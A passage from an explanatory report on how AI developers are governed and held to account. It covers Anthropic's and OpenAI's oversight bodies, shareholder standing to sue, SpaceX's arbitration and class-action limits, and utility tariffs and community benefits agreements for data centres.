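- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.
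- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the safety committee can hold back a single model without dismissing anybody. But its independence is limited. According to Fried and Reiter in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Foundation has put all but one of its own directors on the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company's directors are company directors themselves. The overlap makes them better informed, but they would have to admit their own mistakes to correct the company's.

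| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the guardians? | The existing trustees | The Foundation's existing directors |
| What do they know? | Notice of major changes, plus what directors and managers tell them | Nearly everything the company's board knows |
| What can they block? | Nothing directly, but they can replace most of the board | Major transactions and model releases, and they can replace the whole board |
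| Who can remove them? | All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders | A court, if they break charity law, but not investors |
| To whom do they answer? | Under the 2023 terms, the company and large, long-standing shareholders | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |

In both cases the guardians choose their successors, and the people they are meant to protect have no say. At Anthropic, only the company and its larger shareholders can hold the trustees to account, and those are the parties the trustees are supposed to restrain. The attorneys general are a better choice because they are elected officials who represent the public. But they know less than OpenAI about its models and have many other charities to watch. California also gets taxes and jobs from OpenAI, so its attorney general may hesitate to do anything that could drive the company away.

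The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trust does not have. In the earlier example of a release with a 1% chance of disaster, a foundation with 26% of the shares would expect to gain about $2.5 billion, which it could spend on curing diseases. Its directors might sincerely believe that this made the release charitable, even though the expected loss to outsiders would be far larger.

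### What happened when guardians acted

Fried and Reiter have found only three companies in which self-appointed guardians could override investors to protect a mission. The third is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that a group of independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could override it to protect the brand's integrity and "social mission".

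For about two decades, Unilever and these directors settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Some customers began a boycott, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever and the directors ended up in court. The announcement led to a deal in 2022 in which Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, although the directors had considered those sales contrary to their mission.

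Fried and Reiter add that Unilever lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth, and that its chief executive resigned. Ben & Jerry's was probably not the main reason for either. Unilever's shares fell sharply in January 2022 after news of its £50 billion bid for a consumer-health business, a bid its investors disliked. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that the guardians failed than of how much they cost Unilever.

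OpenAI's crisis came closer to destroying a company. On 17 November 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no detailed reasons and told Microsoft, the largest investor, only minutes before the announcement. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to profit from a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had lost their seats.

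Neither investors nor employees could remove those directors under the charity's rules. The investors and employees still prevailed because the company was worth little without its staff. The directors were also badly informed. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Fried and Reiter believe the directors acted partly for reasons of safety. OpenAI disputes this. According to its summary of an outside law firm's review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and was unrelated to the safety of its products. If OpenAI is right, nobody has yet seen guardians try to block a dangerous model. The crisis still showed how much harm a threatened walkout can do, which guardians at any AI developer would have to consider.

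A walkout makes it much more costly for guardians to act. In the release example, where a disaster does $3 trillion of harm, guardians who care about everyone should block the release if the chance of disaster is above about 0.66%. Now suppose that blocking it carries a 50% risk of a walkout that destroys $500 billion of value. The expected cost of acting is $250 billion, and blocking is worthwhile only if:

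chance of disaster × $3,020 billion > $20 billion + $250 billion

This requires a chance of disaster of at least 8.9%, about thirteen times the original threshold. If the employees would build the same model at their next employer, blocking it might achieve nothing. Guardians who can hold back one model for two months are less likely to provoke a walkout than guardians who can only dismiss people, so OpenAI's safety committee could reasonably act on a much smaller chance of disaster.

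### Too much interference or too little

Fried and Reiter conclude from these cases that guardians can be "worse than useless". Because guardians do not answer to investors and have no financial reason to be careful, they may ruin the company and set back their own mission. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe after 2023 because several safety-minded researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, left to start rival companies. They think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce this danger. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement because shareholders could use the fail-safe to remove guardians who went too far.

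Their argument is strongest on ordinary losses. A small shareholder can lose her savings to a badly judged intervention, and she cannot vote out the people responsible. But both failures may have happened because the guardians had too little power, not too much. Unilever found a way round the independent directors, and OpenAI's employees forced the board to give in. The researchers who left OpenAI might have gone even if Altman had never been dismissed.

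The listing has also weakened the case for Anthropic's fail-safe. If all seven founders must approve its use, ordinary investors cannot use it on their own, however badly the trustees behave. It protects the founders from the trust, but it protects other shareholders only when they agree with the founders. For outsiders, the fail-safe is mostly a danger, because its most likely use is to remove trustees who want to delay a profitable model.

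*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that AI companies with such structures will drift towards profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used the term "amoral drift" for what can happen when a bidder offers a high price for a company that gives up profit on principle. Each small shareholder knows that refusing to sell will not stop the takeover, so she sells even if she wants the company to keep its principles. The Class F and Class T shares rule out a hostile takeover of Anthropic, but pressure could still come from people the company cannot do without, such as researchers who want their shares to rise and suppliers who expect payment under its long computing contracts.

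Anthropic's behaviour so far gives this prediction mixed support. NPR reports that in April 2026 the company restricted its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Less than three months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with additional safeguards. It also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government then labelled it a "supply chain risk". A company that cared only about profit would probably have agreed to these uses. But we can learn little about the trust from these decisions, because the founders apparently agreed with them. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told NPR that the agreement between the trust and the founders helped delay Mythos, but at a time when Anthropic believed it was ahead of its rivals.

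Another critic, Weiss, finds that such structures add little. That is true when guardians and controllers agree, because the company would have made the same decision anyway. Guardians can make a difference only in a dispute that the controllers are unwilling or unable to end by removing them. Such disputes may be rare, but a single one could concern a model capable of causing a $10 trillion disaster. If that disaster had a 1% chance of happening and guardians had a 5% chance of preventing it, they would save outsiders an expected $5 billion.

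### The companies' defence

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Class F share lets them turn down profits without risking defeat in a shareholder vote. Anthropic warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, and said the company would not give in to business or political pressure.

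This is a reasonable case for protecting the founders from impatient investors, but it does not cover who protects everyone else if the founders are wrong. They have told investors that they must stay at the frontier to influence how AI develops, and people who believe that can persuade themselves to release a model too early. A promise to take as long as necessary also lets the founders decide how long that is.

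Founders' control need not hurt small shareholders financially. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed comparable shares by 2.4 points. The unequal votes may not have caused the higher returns. Lichtenberg notes that many companies with unequal votes are ones investors especially want to own, and founders of promising companies can insist on keeping control, while founders of weaker ones have to give it up to raise money. Three years of share prices also do not measure the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

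OpenAI can point out that the Foundation holds more formal power than Anthropic's trust and that no group of shareholders can dissolve it. If OpenAI succeeds commercially, the Foundation, a charity, also becomes richer, so part of the gain goes to people who own no shares. In a catastrophe, though, the Foundation's stake would be worth little or nothing, so it could not help to compensate those people.

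### Changes that would help

Some of these weaknesses would be easy to fix. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement, so that investors and the public could see exactly which votes can end the trust. Its charter could let the trust's remaining directors cast the vote of an empty seat until the trustees fill it. The trustees could have a budget for their own technical advisers and the right to see every safety assessment before a release. OpenAI could put more people who do not also run the company on its Foundation's board.

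A larger change would be to let the trust delay any model's release for 60 days without giving a reason that would satisfy a court. If the company were worth $1.1 trillion and a delay cost it $2 billion, a mistaken delay would cost a shareholder with $10,000 of stock about $18. A delay that cut the chance of a $3 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.9% would reduce the combined expected losses of outsiders and shareholders by $3 billion. Shareholders could limit the cost of overcautious trustees by allowing only one such delay per model.

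The fail-safe needs its own delay. If the founders had to announce publicly that they wanted to dissolve the trust, then wait 90 days while it kept its powers, they could no longer settle a dispute over a release by removing the trustees the same week. Employees, regulators and customers would learn that the trustees charged with protecting the mission had objected to something, and the trustees would have three months to explain their objection.

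## Who can take the company to court over its governance

A judge will examine whether directors did their duty only if someone with standing (the right to sue) brings a case. Most of the people who could lose from a developer's decisions do not have standing, and a company's bylaws (its internal rules) can also deny it to most of its shareholders.

### Direct, class and derivative suits

A shareholder brings a direct suit over her own loss, for example from a misleading prospectus, and keeps the money if she wins. In a class action, she sues for everyone in the same position, and the result binds those who do not opt out. In a derivative suit, she sues on the company's behalf, usually because its directors or controllers harmed it, and any damages go to the company.

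Without class actions, most small shareholders could not afford to sue. In the earlier example, a hidden fault cost buyers in Anthropic's offering $23 a share. Someone with 100 shares would lose $2,300 but would have to spend far more than that on lawyers and expert witnesses. Because Anthropic sold about 1.13 billion shares to the public, the buyers could together claim up to $26 billion, and a law firm would readily finance that case for a share of the recovery. *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*, by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, reports that class-action settlements returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024, while SEC enforcement recovered $345 million. Other shareholders bore part of that $3.7 billion, because the company and its insurers usually pay the settlements.

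A derivative suit does even less for the person who brings it. If Anthropic's directors had to repay the company $1 billion, a shareholder with $10,000 of stock would be about $9 better off. Such suits are useful mainly because directors fear them. In Delaware, a shareholder needs only one share to bring most derivative suits, but she must have owned it when the wrong happened. She must also ask the board to sue first, or show that at least half the directors could not consider her request impartially.

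A man with nine Tesla shares brought the best-known recent case. In 2024 he persuaded Delaware's Court of Chancery to cancel Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package. The state's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025 and awarded one dollar in damages (National Law Review, *SpaceX IPO Governance*, 2026).

People other than shareholders have much narrower rights.

| Who | What they can enforce | What usually stops them |
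|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Directors' duties, and their own rights under securities law | Minimum holdings, the board's right to decide first, restrictive bylaws |
| Creditors | Their contracts; directors' duties only after insolvency, on the company's behalf | Insolvency comes too late |
| Attorneys general | A charity's purpose, and state laws on consumers and AI safety | Few staff, and many other cases |
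| Donors to a charity | Conditions they attached to a gift | Most gifts have no such conditions |
| Outsiders | Nothing about governance, though they may sue over their own injuries | Directors owe them no duty |

Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. An attorney general seems very unlikely to do this to a trillion-dollar employer whose directors neglected a public purpose.

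### How SpaceX limits its shareholders

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged in February 2026 with xAI, which develops the Grok models. In June, SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares to the public at $135 each, valuing the company at $1.77 trillion.

SpaceX's amended registration statement, the *S-1/A*, explains why public shareholders cannot outvote Musk. They hold Class A shares with one vote each, while Class B shares have ten. Class B holders also choose 51% of the directors, rounded up, which makes five on a board of nine. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. He owns 93.6% of Class B and has 85.1% of all votes, according to National Law Review, and the arrangement has no end date.

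Under SpaceX's bylaws, shareholders who cannot win a vote can bring a derivative suit only if they hold, alone or as a group, at least 3% of the shares. That was about 393 million shares, worth $53 billion at the offer price. A group whose members each held $10,000 of stock would need 5.3 million members. Fortune (2026) reports that pension officials from New York and California objected to the rule in a letter. According to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*, pension officials thought it likely that only Musk could meet the threshold. Index-fund managers might reach 3% in time, but they rarely bring derivative suits.

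Texas, where SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware in 2024, has allowed listed companies to set such thresholds since 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge there enforced one against Vladimir Gusinsky, who had sued the directors of Southwest Airlines while owning 100 shares, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). The threshold was about 17 million shares. Sidley reports that Gusinsky argued the directors had adopted the rule to entrench themselves, but the judge dismissed the case permanently.

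According to Foley's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law*, the judge also held that a derivative proceeding begins when the shareholder files a complaint, not when she sends the board a letter demanding action. A Texas board that receives such a letter may therefore still have time to adopt a threshold. Texas state courts do not have to follow a federal trial judge and could disagree.

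A reasonable argument for a minimum shareholding is that, without one, anyone can buy one share and sue, and the company must pay for its defence even if the claim is weak. National Law Review advises Texas companies worried about "lawyer-driven actions" to consider a threshold. But a 3% threshold at SpaceX keeps out large pension funds as well as people who bought a share in order to sue.

### Where a SpaceX shareholder must sue

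The bylaws also control where shareholders can bring their own claims, including those against Musk, the directors and the banks that sold the shares. A case moves to the next forum on this list only after a court has ruled that the previous one is unavailable and that ruling can no longer be appealed.

1. The shareholder starts in the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024.
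2. If that court cannot take the case, it goes to arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide it instead of a judge.
3. If the arbitration clause turns out to be unenforceable, the case goes to the federal court in Houston.
4. If that court lacks jurisdiction, the state courts of Harris County hear it.

A shareholder could spend years establishing where her case should be heard. At every stage she must sue individually rather than as part of a class, although SpaceX can ask to combine similar cases. SpaceX concedes that suing may cost some shareholders more than they could recover. The shareholder also gives up any right to a jury. This matters little in a suit over directors' duties, since Delaware's Court of Chancery has no juries either, but it could matter in a securities-fraud case.

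Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, says in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that this would split securities claims between the Business Court and arbitration. Claims over a false prospectus under the Securities Act of 1933 stay in the Business Court because state courts can hear them. Only federal courts can hear fraud claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, including those under Rule 10b-5, so Manesh expects these to fail in the Business Court and end up in arbitration. He thinks SpaceX's lawyers planned it that way. SpaceX maintains that the Business Court can hear the 1934 Act claims, but admits that its position is "untested".

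SpaceX's arbitration closely resembles a trial. The arbitrators must follow Texas's rules of evidence and give written reasons, and a court may correct their legal errors. If shareholders bring more than three similar claims within three years, all but the first must wait. The later claimants can see how the first case went, but its result does not bind them, and each must still pay for her own case. Manesh concludes that SpaceX has copied nearly everything from federal litigation except the class action.

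### Why the SEC allowed it

The SEC had historically opposed such clauses and could discourage them when companies went public. A company going public normally asks SEC staff to declare its registration statement effective on a chosen day, and the staff must consider investor protection before agreeing. The SEC's policy statement *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers* (17 September 2025) announced that an arbitration clause would no longer affect that decision. The staff now check only whether the company has disclosed the clause adequately.

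The SEC based its change of policy on a line of Supreme Court rulings. In 1953 the Court held that investors could not sign away their right to go to court under the 1933 Act. In 1987 and 1989 it decided that the securities laws forbid investors to waive a company's substantive obligations, such as the duty not to mislead buyers, but allow them to waive the right to have a judge decide. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), it enforced a clause requiring individual arbitration even though arbitrating alone would have cost each claimant more than the claimant could win. That was an antitrust case, but the SEC reasoned that the securities laws do not guarantee an affordable way to pursue every claim either.

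The rulings from the 1980s concerned customers who had signed contracts with their brokers, whereas someone who buys SpaceX shares does not sign a contract with the company. Courts generally treat buying a share as consent to the company's bylaws, even if the buyer never read them, so this difference may not help shareholders much. The SEC also pointed out that in 2010 Congress let it restrict arbitration between brokers and customers, and inferred that Congress had not meant to exempt shareholders' claims from arbitration. Opponents can reply that Congress had little reason to restrict clauses that the SEC was already discouraging.

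The SEC declined to say whether any particular clause is enforceable or good for investors. It left the first question to the courts.

### Will the waivers stand?

SpaceX's ban on class actions has stronger legal protection in arbitration than in court. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 protects agreements to arbitrate, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld class waivers in them. A waiver that applies in the Business Court lacks that protection. According to a National Law Review interview with Manesh, shareholders can argue there that the waiver is unconscionable under state contract law, that it violates public policy, or that the securities laws forbid it.

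SpaceX can answer that a class action is only a procedure, and that since the 1980s the Supreme Court has let investors waive procedures. Shareholders can reply that a company has little reason to obey the law if nobody can afford to enforce it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2013, but that case was about arbitration, so a judge could still accept the argument for the Business Court.

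Even a victory could be expensive for SpaceX. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* that lawyers expect a court challenge and perhaps an impractical number of arbitrations. If 20,000 shareholders each brought a claim and SpaceX spent $100,000 defending each one, it would spend $2 billion. In a class action, it could have settled with nearly all of them at once. Manesh knew of only one other listed company with a comparable clause, Zion Oil & Gas, which had also moved to Texas.

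### Delaware's rule

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies and would have more trouble copying SpaceX. Under section 115 of the Delaware Code, a company's charter and bylaws may not stop shareholders from bringing claims about directors' duties in Delaware's courts. Since 2025, the charter and bylaws must also leave shareholders at least one court in the state for other claims related to the company's business, including claims under federal securities law. Section 109 bans bylaws that make shareholders pay the company's legal fees.

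Lawyers disagree about whether these rules would survive a challenge. The Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration for worse treatment, even indirectly. Section 115 never mentions arbitration, but its legislative history indicates that Delaware meant to prevent it. In a novel defence of the statute, Manesh argues that the state is a party to the contract between a company and its shareholders, so without Delaware's consent there is no arbitration agreement for the federal law to protect. A court might find this unpersuasive, since states usually regulate contracts without becoming parties to them.

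A company can also leave Delaware, which normally requires the board's approval and a majority of the votes. At Anthropic the founders have about 61% of the general vote, so the directors chosen by its trust would be the main obstacle to leaving.

### What $2 million of stock buys

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty in a public benefit corporation only if they together own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

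At the $83 offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 Anthropic shares, while 2% of the company would have cost about $22 billion. Two hundred people with $10,000 each could meet the threshold together, as could a charity concerned about AI safety, which would still own the shares afterwards. To bring a derivative suit, however, the charity would have to buy the shares before the decision it wanted to challenge. When investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the spring of 2026, its shareholders would have needed 2%, or about $17 billion, because the company was still private.

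The plaintiffs must meet the threshold on the day they sue. If bad news cut Anthropic's share price by 90%, to $8.30, they would need about 241,000 shares, so a group that had just enough shares before a disaster could lose its standing to sue because the disaster lowered the price.

Winning is much harder than getting into court, because the balancing test is lenient toward directors. Damages would be rare, so the most likely remedy is a court order. If a board approved a risky model in ten minutes without opening the safety assessment, a judge could find that the directors had not informed themselves and suspend the release until they did. The directors might then read the assessment and approve the same model, so the plaintiffs would have won a delay of a few weeks. The plaintiffs would probably also have obtained internal documents, and a settlement might add a safety committee or an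 outside audit.

Shareholders can also use section 367 to demand less caution. The board must balance their financial interests with others, so an investor with $2 million of stock could claim that a six-month delay sacrificed too much profit. She would probably lose too, because the test is lenient toward directors. Pension funds that hold shares across the whole market are better placed to speak for the public, because a disaster would damage their other investments.

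To be much help against a catastrophic loss, a lawsuit has to come before the disaster. If a model did $10 trillion of harm and the company went bankrupt, the company's claims against its directors would pass to a bankruptcy trustee. Even if the trustee recovered $10 billion from the directors and their insurers, that would cover only 0.1% of the harm.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a charity and gave it tens of millions of dollars, tried as a donor to enforce its original charitable purpose. He sued in federal court in August 2024, more than five years after OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, claiming that its leaders had used money meant for a charity to build a business. Outlook Business puts his claim at $150 billion. The court dismissed the case in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

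The dismissal shows how easily a donor can miss the right time to sue, though it did not establish that OpenAI had kept its promises. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages over several years. A donor who sues early may have little harm to show, but one who waits until the change is unmistakable may miss the deadline. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, which is one reason public officials are better placed to enforce a purpose that a company can erode slowly. Such officials obtained promises from OpenAI in 2025 without a trial.

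Donors also have to show that they have the right to sue, and those who gave money without conditions usually cannot. In California, a charity's directors and officers can sue, as can people with a contractual or property interest in its assets and anyone the attorney general authorises. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he could not sue as a current director. A large donor who wants to protect a mission should therefore put the purpose in a written agreement, say who may enforce it, and require notice of any change in the charity's structure.

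Musk could afford years of litigation against one of the world's richest start-ups, but he also owned a competitor. Few people without such an interest would pay for a case like this, so the public cannot count on a private donor to protect a charity's mission.

### Reading a company's bylaws

A listed company attaches its charter and bylaws to its registration statement and usually summarises them under "Description of Capital Stock". Anyone judging how well shareholders could enforce their rights should look for the following.

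- The state of incorporation, and whose votes could move the company elsewhere.
- The minimum holding for a derivative suit, converted into dollars. At SpaceX it applies to anyone who wants to "institute or maintain" a suit, so a group whose members sell some shares halfway through could lose its case.
- The court where a claim must start, and what has to happen before it can go anywhere else.
- Any ban on "class", "collective" or "mass" actions. A ban that also covers cases in court goes further than one limited to arbitration, but is easier to challenge.
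- Whether controllers and the banks that sold the shares can use these restrictions too.
- Who pays the winner's legal fees.
- Whether the board can change the bylaws without a shareholder vote, since it could then add a restriction after a dispute has begun.
- In a public benefit corporation, whether the charter makes a failure to balance interests a breach of loyalty, which would expose directors to damages.

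## Contracts that protect host communities and electricity customers

Most people who live near a data centre, or share a power grid with one, own no special stake in the developer and have no say in its governance. But the developer needs a grid connection and a building permit, and often water and a tax break, so regulators and local governments can demand protection for these people before construction starts.

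### How local people end up paying

A regulated American utility traditionally recovers the cost of new power plants and lines, plus a profit, through its customers' bills, as HPPR's *Xcel proposes new rate scale for data centers to shield consumers* (2026) explains. This works well for a new housing estate, because homes keep using electricity for decades. A data centre is much larger and may close. One proposed for Delaware City would use 1,200 megawatts, while the state's summer peak is about 2,700 megawatts, according to EIN Presswire's *Delaware PSC Opens Docket for Large Load Tariff, Pauses Interconnections* (2025).

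Michigan Public's *Michigan regulator approves plan to shield residential customers* (2025) warns that if demand for AI fell after a utility had built equipment for an AI customer, the utility's other customers would have to pay for the unused equipment. Utilities call this a stranded cost.

Data centres can also raise other customers' bills even if they stay. PJM, the grid operator for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available. According to The Allegheny Front's *PA electric utility agrees to limit data center costs*, the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day in the 2023 auction to $333, the maximum allowed, in December 2025, and PJM blames data centres. A contract that makes one data centre pay for its own power lines does not protect other customers from this increase.

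Host communities can also lose money through tax breaks. If a data centre would have come anyway, a community that grants it an 80% property-tax break gives up four fifths of that revenue and gains nothing. Celaya Solutions' *What El Paso gave up for one data center*, an unsigned critique, reports that El Paso, Texas, granted two 80% property-tax breaks and more than $14 million in cash and land for a project with 50 jobs and no limits on water or power. Anyone relying on those figures should check them against the agreements.

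### What Ohio requires

A tariff sets out a utility's prices and other contract terms, and state regulators must approve it. They approved 29 special tariffs for very large users in 2025, and another 77 were pending by April 2026, according to HPPR. AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus, has had one for data centres since 23 July 2025, according to its *Data Center Tariff*.

The version that AEP Ohio (2026) issued in August covers data centres above 25 MW. A new data centre that contracts for 200 MW must pay for at least 170 MW, or 85%, even if it uses only 50 MW. These minimum payments mostly cover grid costs, because customers can buy the electricity itself from competing suppliers.

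The contract lasts for a build-up period of up to four years plus another eight years at full capacity. A customer can leave after five of those eight years by paying an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges. It would have owed the same amount by staying for the last three years, so leaving early saves it nothing on the minimum charges. A customer that cancels before AEP Ohio connects it must repay all the construction costs.

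New customers must also provide security for half the minimum charges over the whole contract, unless they have a high credit rating and cash of more than ten times that amount. They can deposit cash, obtain a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not) or provide a guarantee from a parent company that meets the same financial tests. The required amount falls by one year's charges for each year the customer pays on time. If the charges were equal every year, a customer with a 12-year contract would start with six years' worth of security and have none after year six, with six years of payments left. AEP Ohio can reassess the amount if the customer's finances change.

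Michigan and Pennsylvania have chosen different terms (*MPSC Approves Consumers Energy Tariff for Large Data Centers*, 2025, and *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers*, both in National Law Review). Pennsylvania's model tariff is guidance, and the state's commission will settle the details for each utility.

| | AEP Ohio | Consumers Energy, Michigan | Pennsylvania's model |
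|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | Above 25 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| Contract length | Build-up of up to 4 years, plus 8 | Build-up of up to 5 years, plus 15 | Build-up of 3 to 5 years, plus at least 5 |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | 80% | At least 80% |
| Exit fee | 3 years of minimum charges, after 5 years at full capacity | All remaining minimum charges | Unrecovered grid costs or remaining minimum charges, whichever is greater |
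| Security | Half of all minimum charges, shrinking each year | Half of the exit fee | All grid costs, shrinking as the project meets milestones |

A regulator can also put data centres in a separate customer class. Utilities divide their costs among classes, such as households and factories, before setting each class's rates. If a data centre is in the same class as factories, the factories may share its costs. Oregon's Pacific Power will have a separate class for computing facilities of 20 MW or more from January 2027, according to T&D World's *Pacific Power Data Center Tariff*. This helps other customers only while the data centres stay, because if they all left, the class would have no customers to charge.

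### Who pays for a stranded $1 billion upgrade

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for one data centre and recovers the money evenly over 20 years. The developer pays $50 million a year and leaves after year five:

$1,000 million − (5 × $50 million) = **$750 million stranded**

The table shows who would pay the $750 million under four contracts. It assumes minimum charges of exactly $50 million a year and no new customer for the capacity, and it leaves out interest and the utility's profit. The second and third contracts follow the Ohio and Michigan rules, with a four-year build-up in Ohio and none in Michigan. By the end of year five, the Ohio developer has spent only one year at full capacity. It cannot yet pay to end its 12-year contract early, so it owes the minimum charges for the remaining seven years.

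| Contract | A signatory with money pays | Other customers pay | A subsidiary with no assets: security pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit fee or security | $0 | $750 million | $0 | $750 million |
| 12 years, Ohio rules | $350 million | $400 million | $50 million | $700 million |
| 15 years, Michigan rules | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million | $500 million |
| Exit fee and security for the full unrecovered cost | $750 million | $0 | $750 million | $0 |

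If a million other customers split a $750 million loss equally, each pays $750, or $50 a year for the remaining 15 years. A regulator might make the utility's shareholders absorb part of the loss.

Under the Ohio and Michigan rules, even a developer with plenty of money leaves some of the utility's costs uncovered, because its contract is shorter than the 20 years the utility needs to recover them. Developers often sign through a subsidiary created for a single project. If that subsidiary has no assets and defaults, the uncovered amount is much larger, because limited liability normally stops the utility from claiming against the parent. Under the Ohio rules, the security would have started at $300 million and fallen to $50 million by the time the subsidiary defaulted.

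A parent company that guaranteed the full $750 million would have to pay as if it had signed the contract itself. But if the parent also went bankrupt and its unsecured creditors recovered 37.5 cents on the dollar, as in the earlier example of a failed developer, the guarantee would bring in only about $281 million. By default, Michigan asks for cash or a letter of credit instead of a parent guarantee. That costs developers more, but it protects customers better when the whole industry is in trouble.

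Michigan also expects the utility to reduce the loss, for example by finding another user for the capacity. This should work if one company fails while its rivals are still growing, but it would work badly if demand for AI collapsed everywhere, since several data centres might close at once and nobody would want their connections.

### Lancaster's community agreement

Tariffs do not cover noise, water or local spending. A city can negotiate these in a community benefits agreement, a binding contract in which a developer promises specified benefits to a municipality or local groups. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, appears to have made the first public one for a data-centre project, according to WRI's *Powering Progress*. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* reports that the city has entered into the agreement, but the terms below come from the November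 2025 draft, City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025).

The project has three buildings on two campuses, and the first tenant is the cloud company CoreWeave. The owners promise the following for 20 years:

- to pay $20 million in stages, half for economic development and half for sustainability and clean energy;
- to use no more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day at each campus;
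- to keep noise at nearby homes and parks no louder than it was before construction;
- to use only clean electricity, or pay set amounts if long-term contracts fall short;
- to reimburse the city for emergency responses, above the first $25,000 each time.

The water cap is strict. The previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. The $20 million is fairly safe because, before construction of the first building, the owners must provide a letter of credit for the full amount or, if the city agrees, a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million. If the owners break another promise and do not fix it within 30 to 60 days, the city can ask a court to order them to comply.

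Other parts of the draft are weaker. The owners are three limited liability companies, and if they break the agreement, the city can recover damages only from their interest in the property. A construction lender would usually have first claim on that property. The owners also owe almost nothing until they have their permits, close a construction loan and start building. If the project stalled before then, the city would get only an early $250,000 payment.

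The city can demand only one noise test every two years in response to complaints. If a cooling fan started to fail a month after a test, the city would have to wait 23 months to demand another, although it could take its own measurements. Residents cannot enforce the agreement because it excludes anyone who did not sign.

### Who negotiates and what they keep secret

In October 2024, two groups filed rival settlements with Ohio's utilities commission. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data-centre company and others signed one. The commission adopted the other, which was signed by AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents households (PUCO, 2025). The Consumers' Counsel argues in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the technology companies' version would have shifted more costs onto residential bills.

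AEP Ohio first asked for a minimum payment of 90%, or 95% for data centres that can be moved, according to S&P Global, so the 85% in the final tariff was already a compromise.

Manufacturers opposed the tariff anyway. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) argues that the commission had no analysis showing that minimum payments were necessary, and cites testimony from the association's own expert that the tariff could cost customers several billion dollars. The association has an interest in the outcome, since its energy group signed the rival settlement. But utilities profit from building, and guaranteed payments make it less risky for them to build too much. Households therefore need their own representative, even when the utility sides with them against the data centres.

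Lancaster was in a weaker position than a regulator that can refuse a connection, because its zoning officer had already advised in February 2025 that existing rules allowed the data centres, and the owners had begun work. In the agreement, the city exempted the project from the new data-centre zoning rules it was drafting, as long as the owners filed plans for the second campus within two years. A community can still get a good deal when it negotiates late, though. Frederick County, Maryland, secured more than $110 million and a cut of nearly 20% in planned construction for a campus it had already approved, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026).

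Secrecy makes it hard to learn from earlier deals. WFAE's *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff* (2026) quotes Will Scott of the Environmental Defense Fund calling Duke Energy's earlier contracts with large users in North Carolina "highly confidential". When the exit fee and security are secret, households cannot work out what they would owe if a data centre closed.

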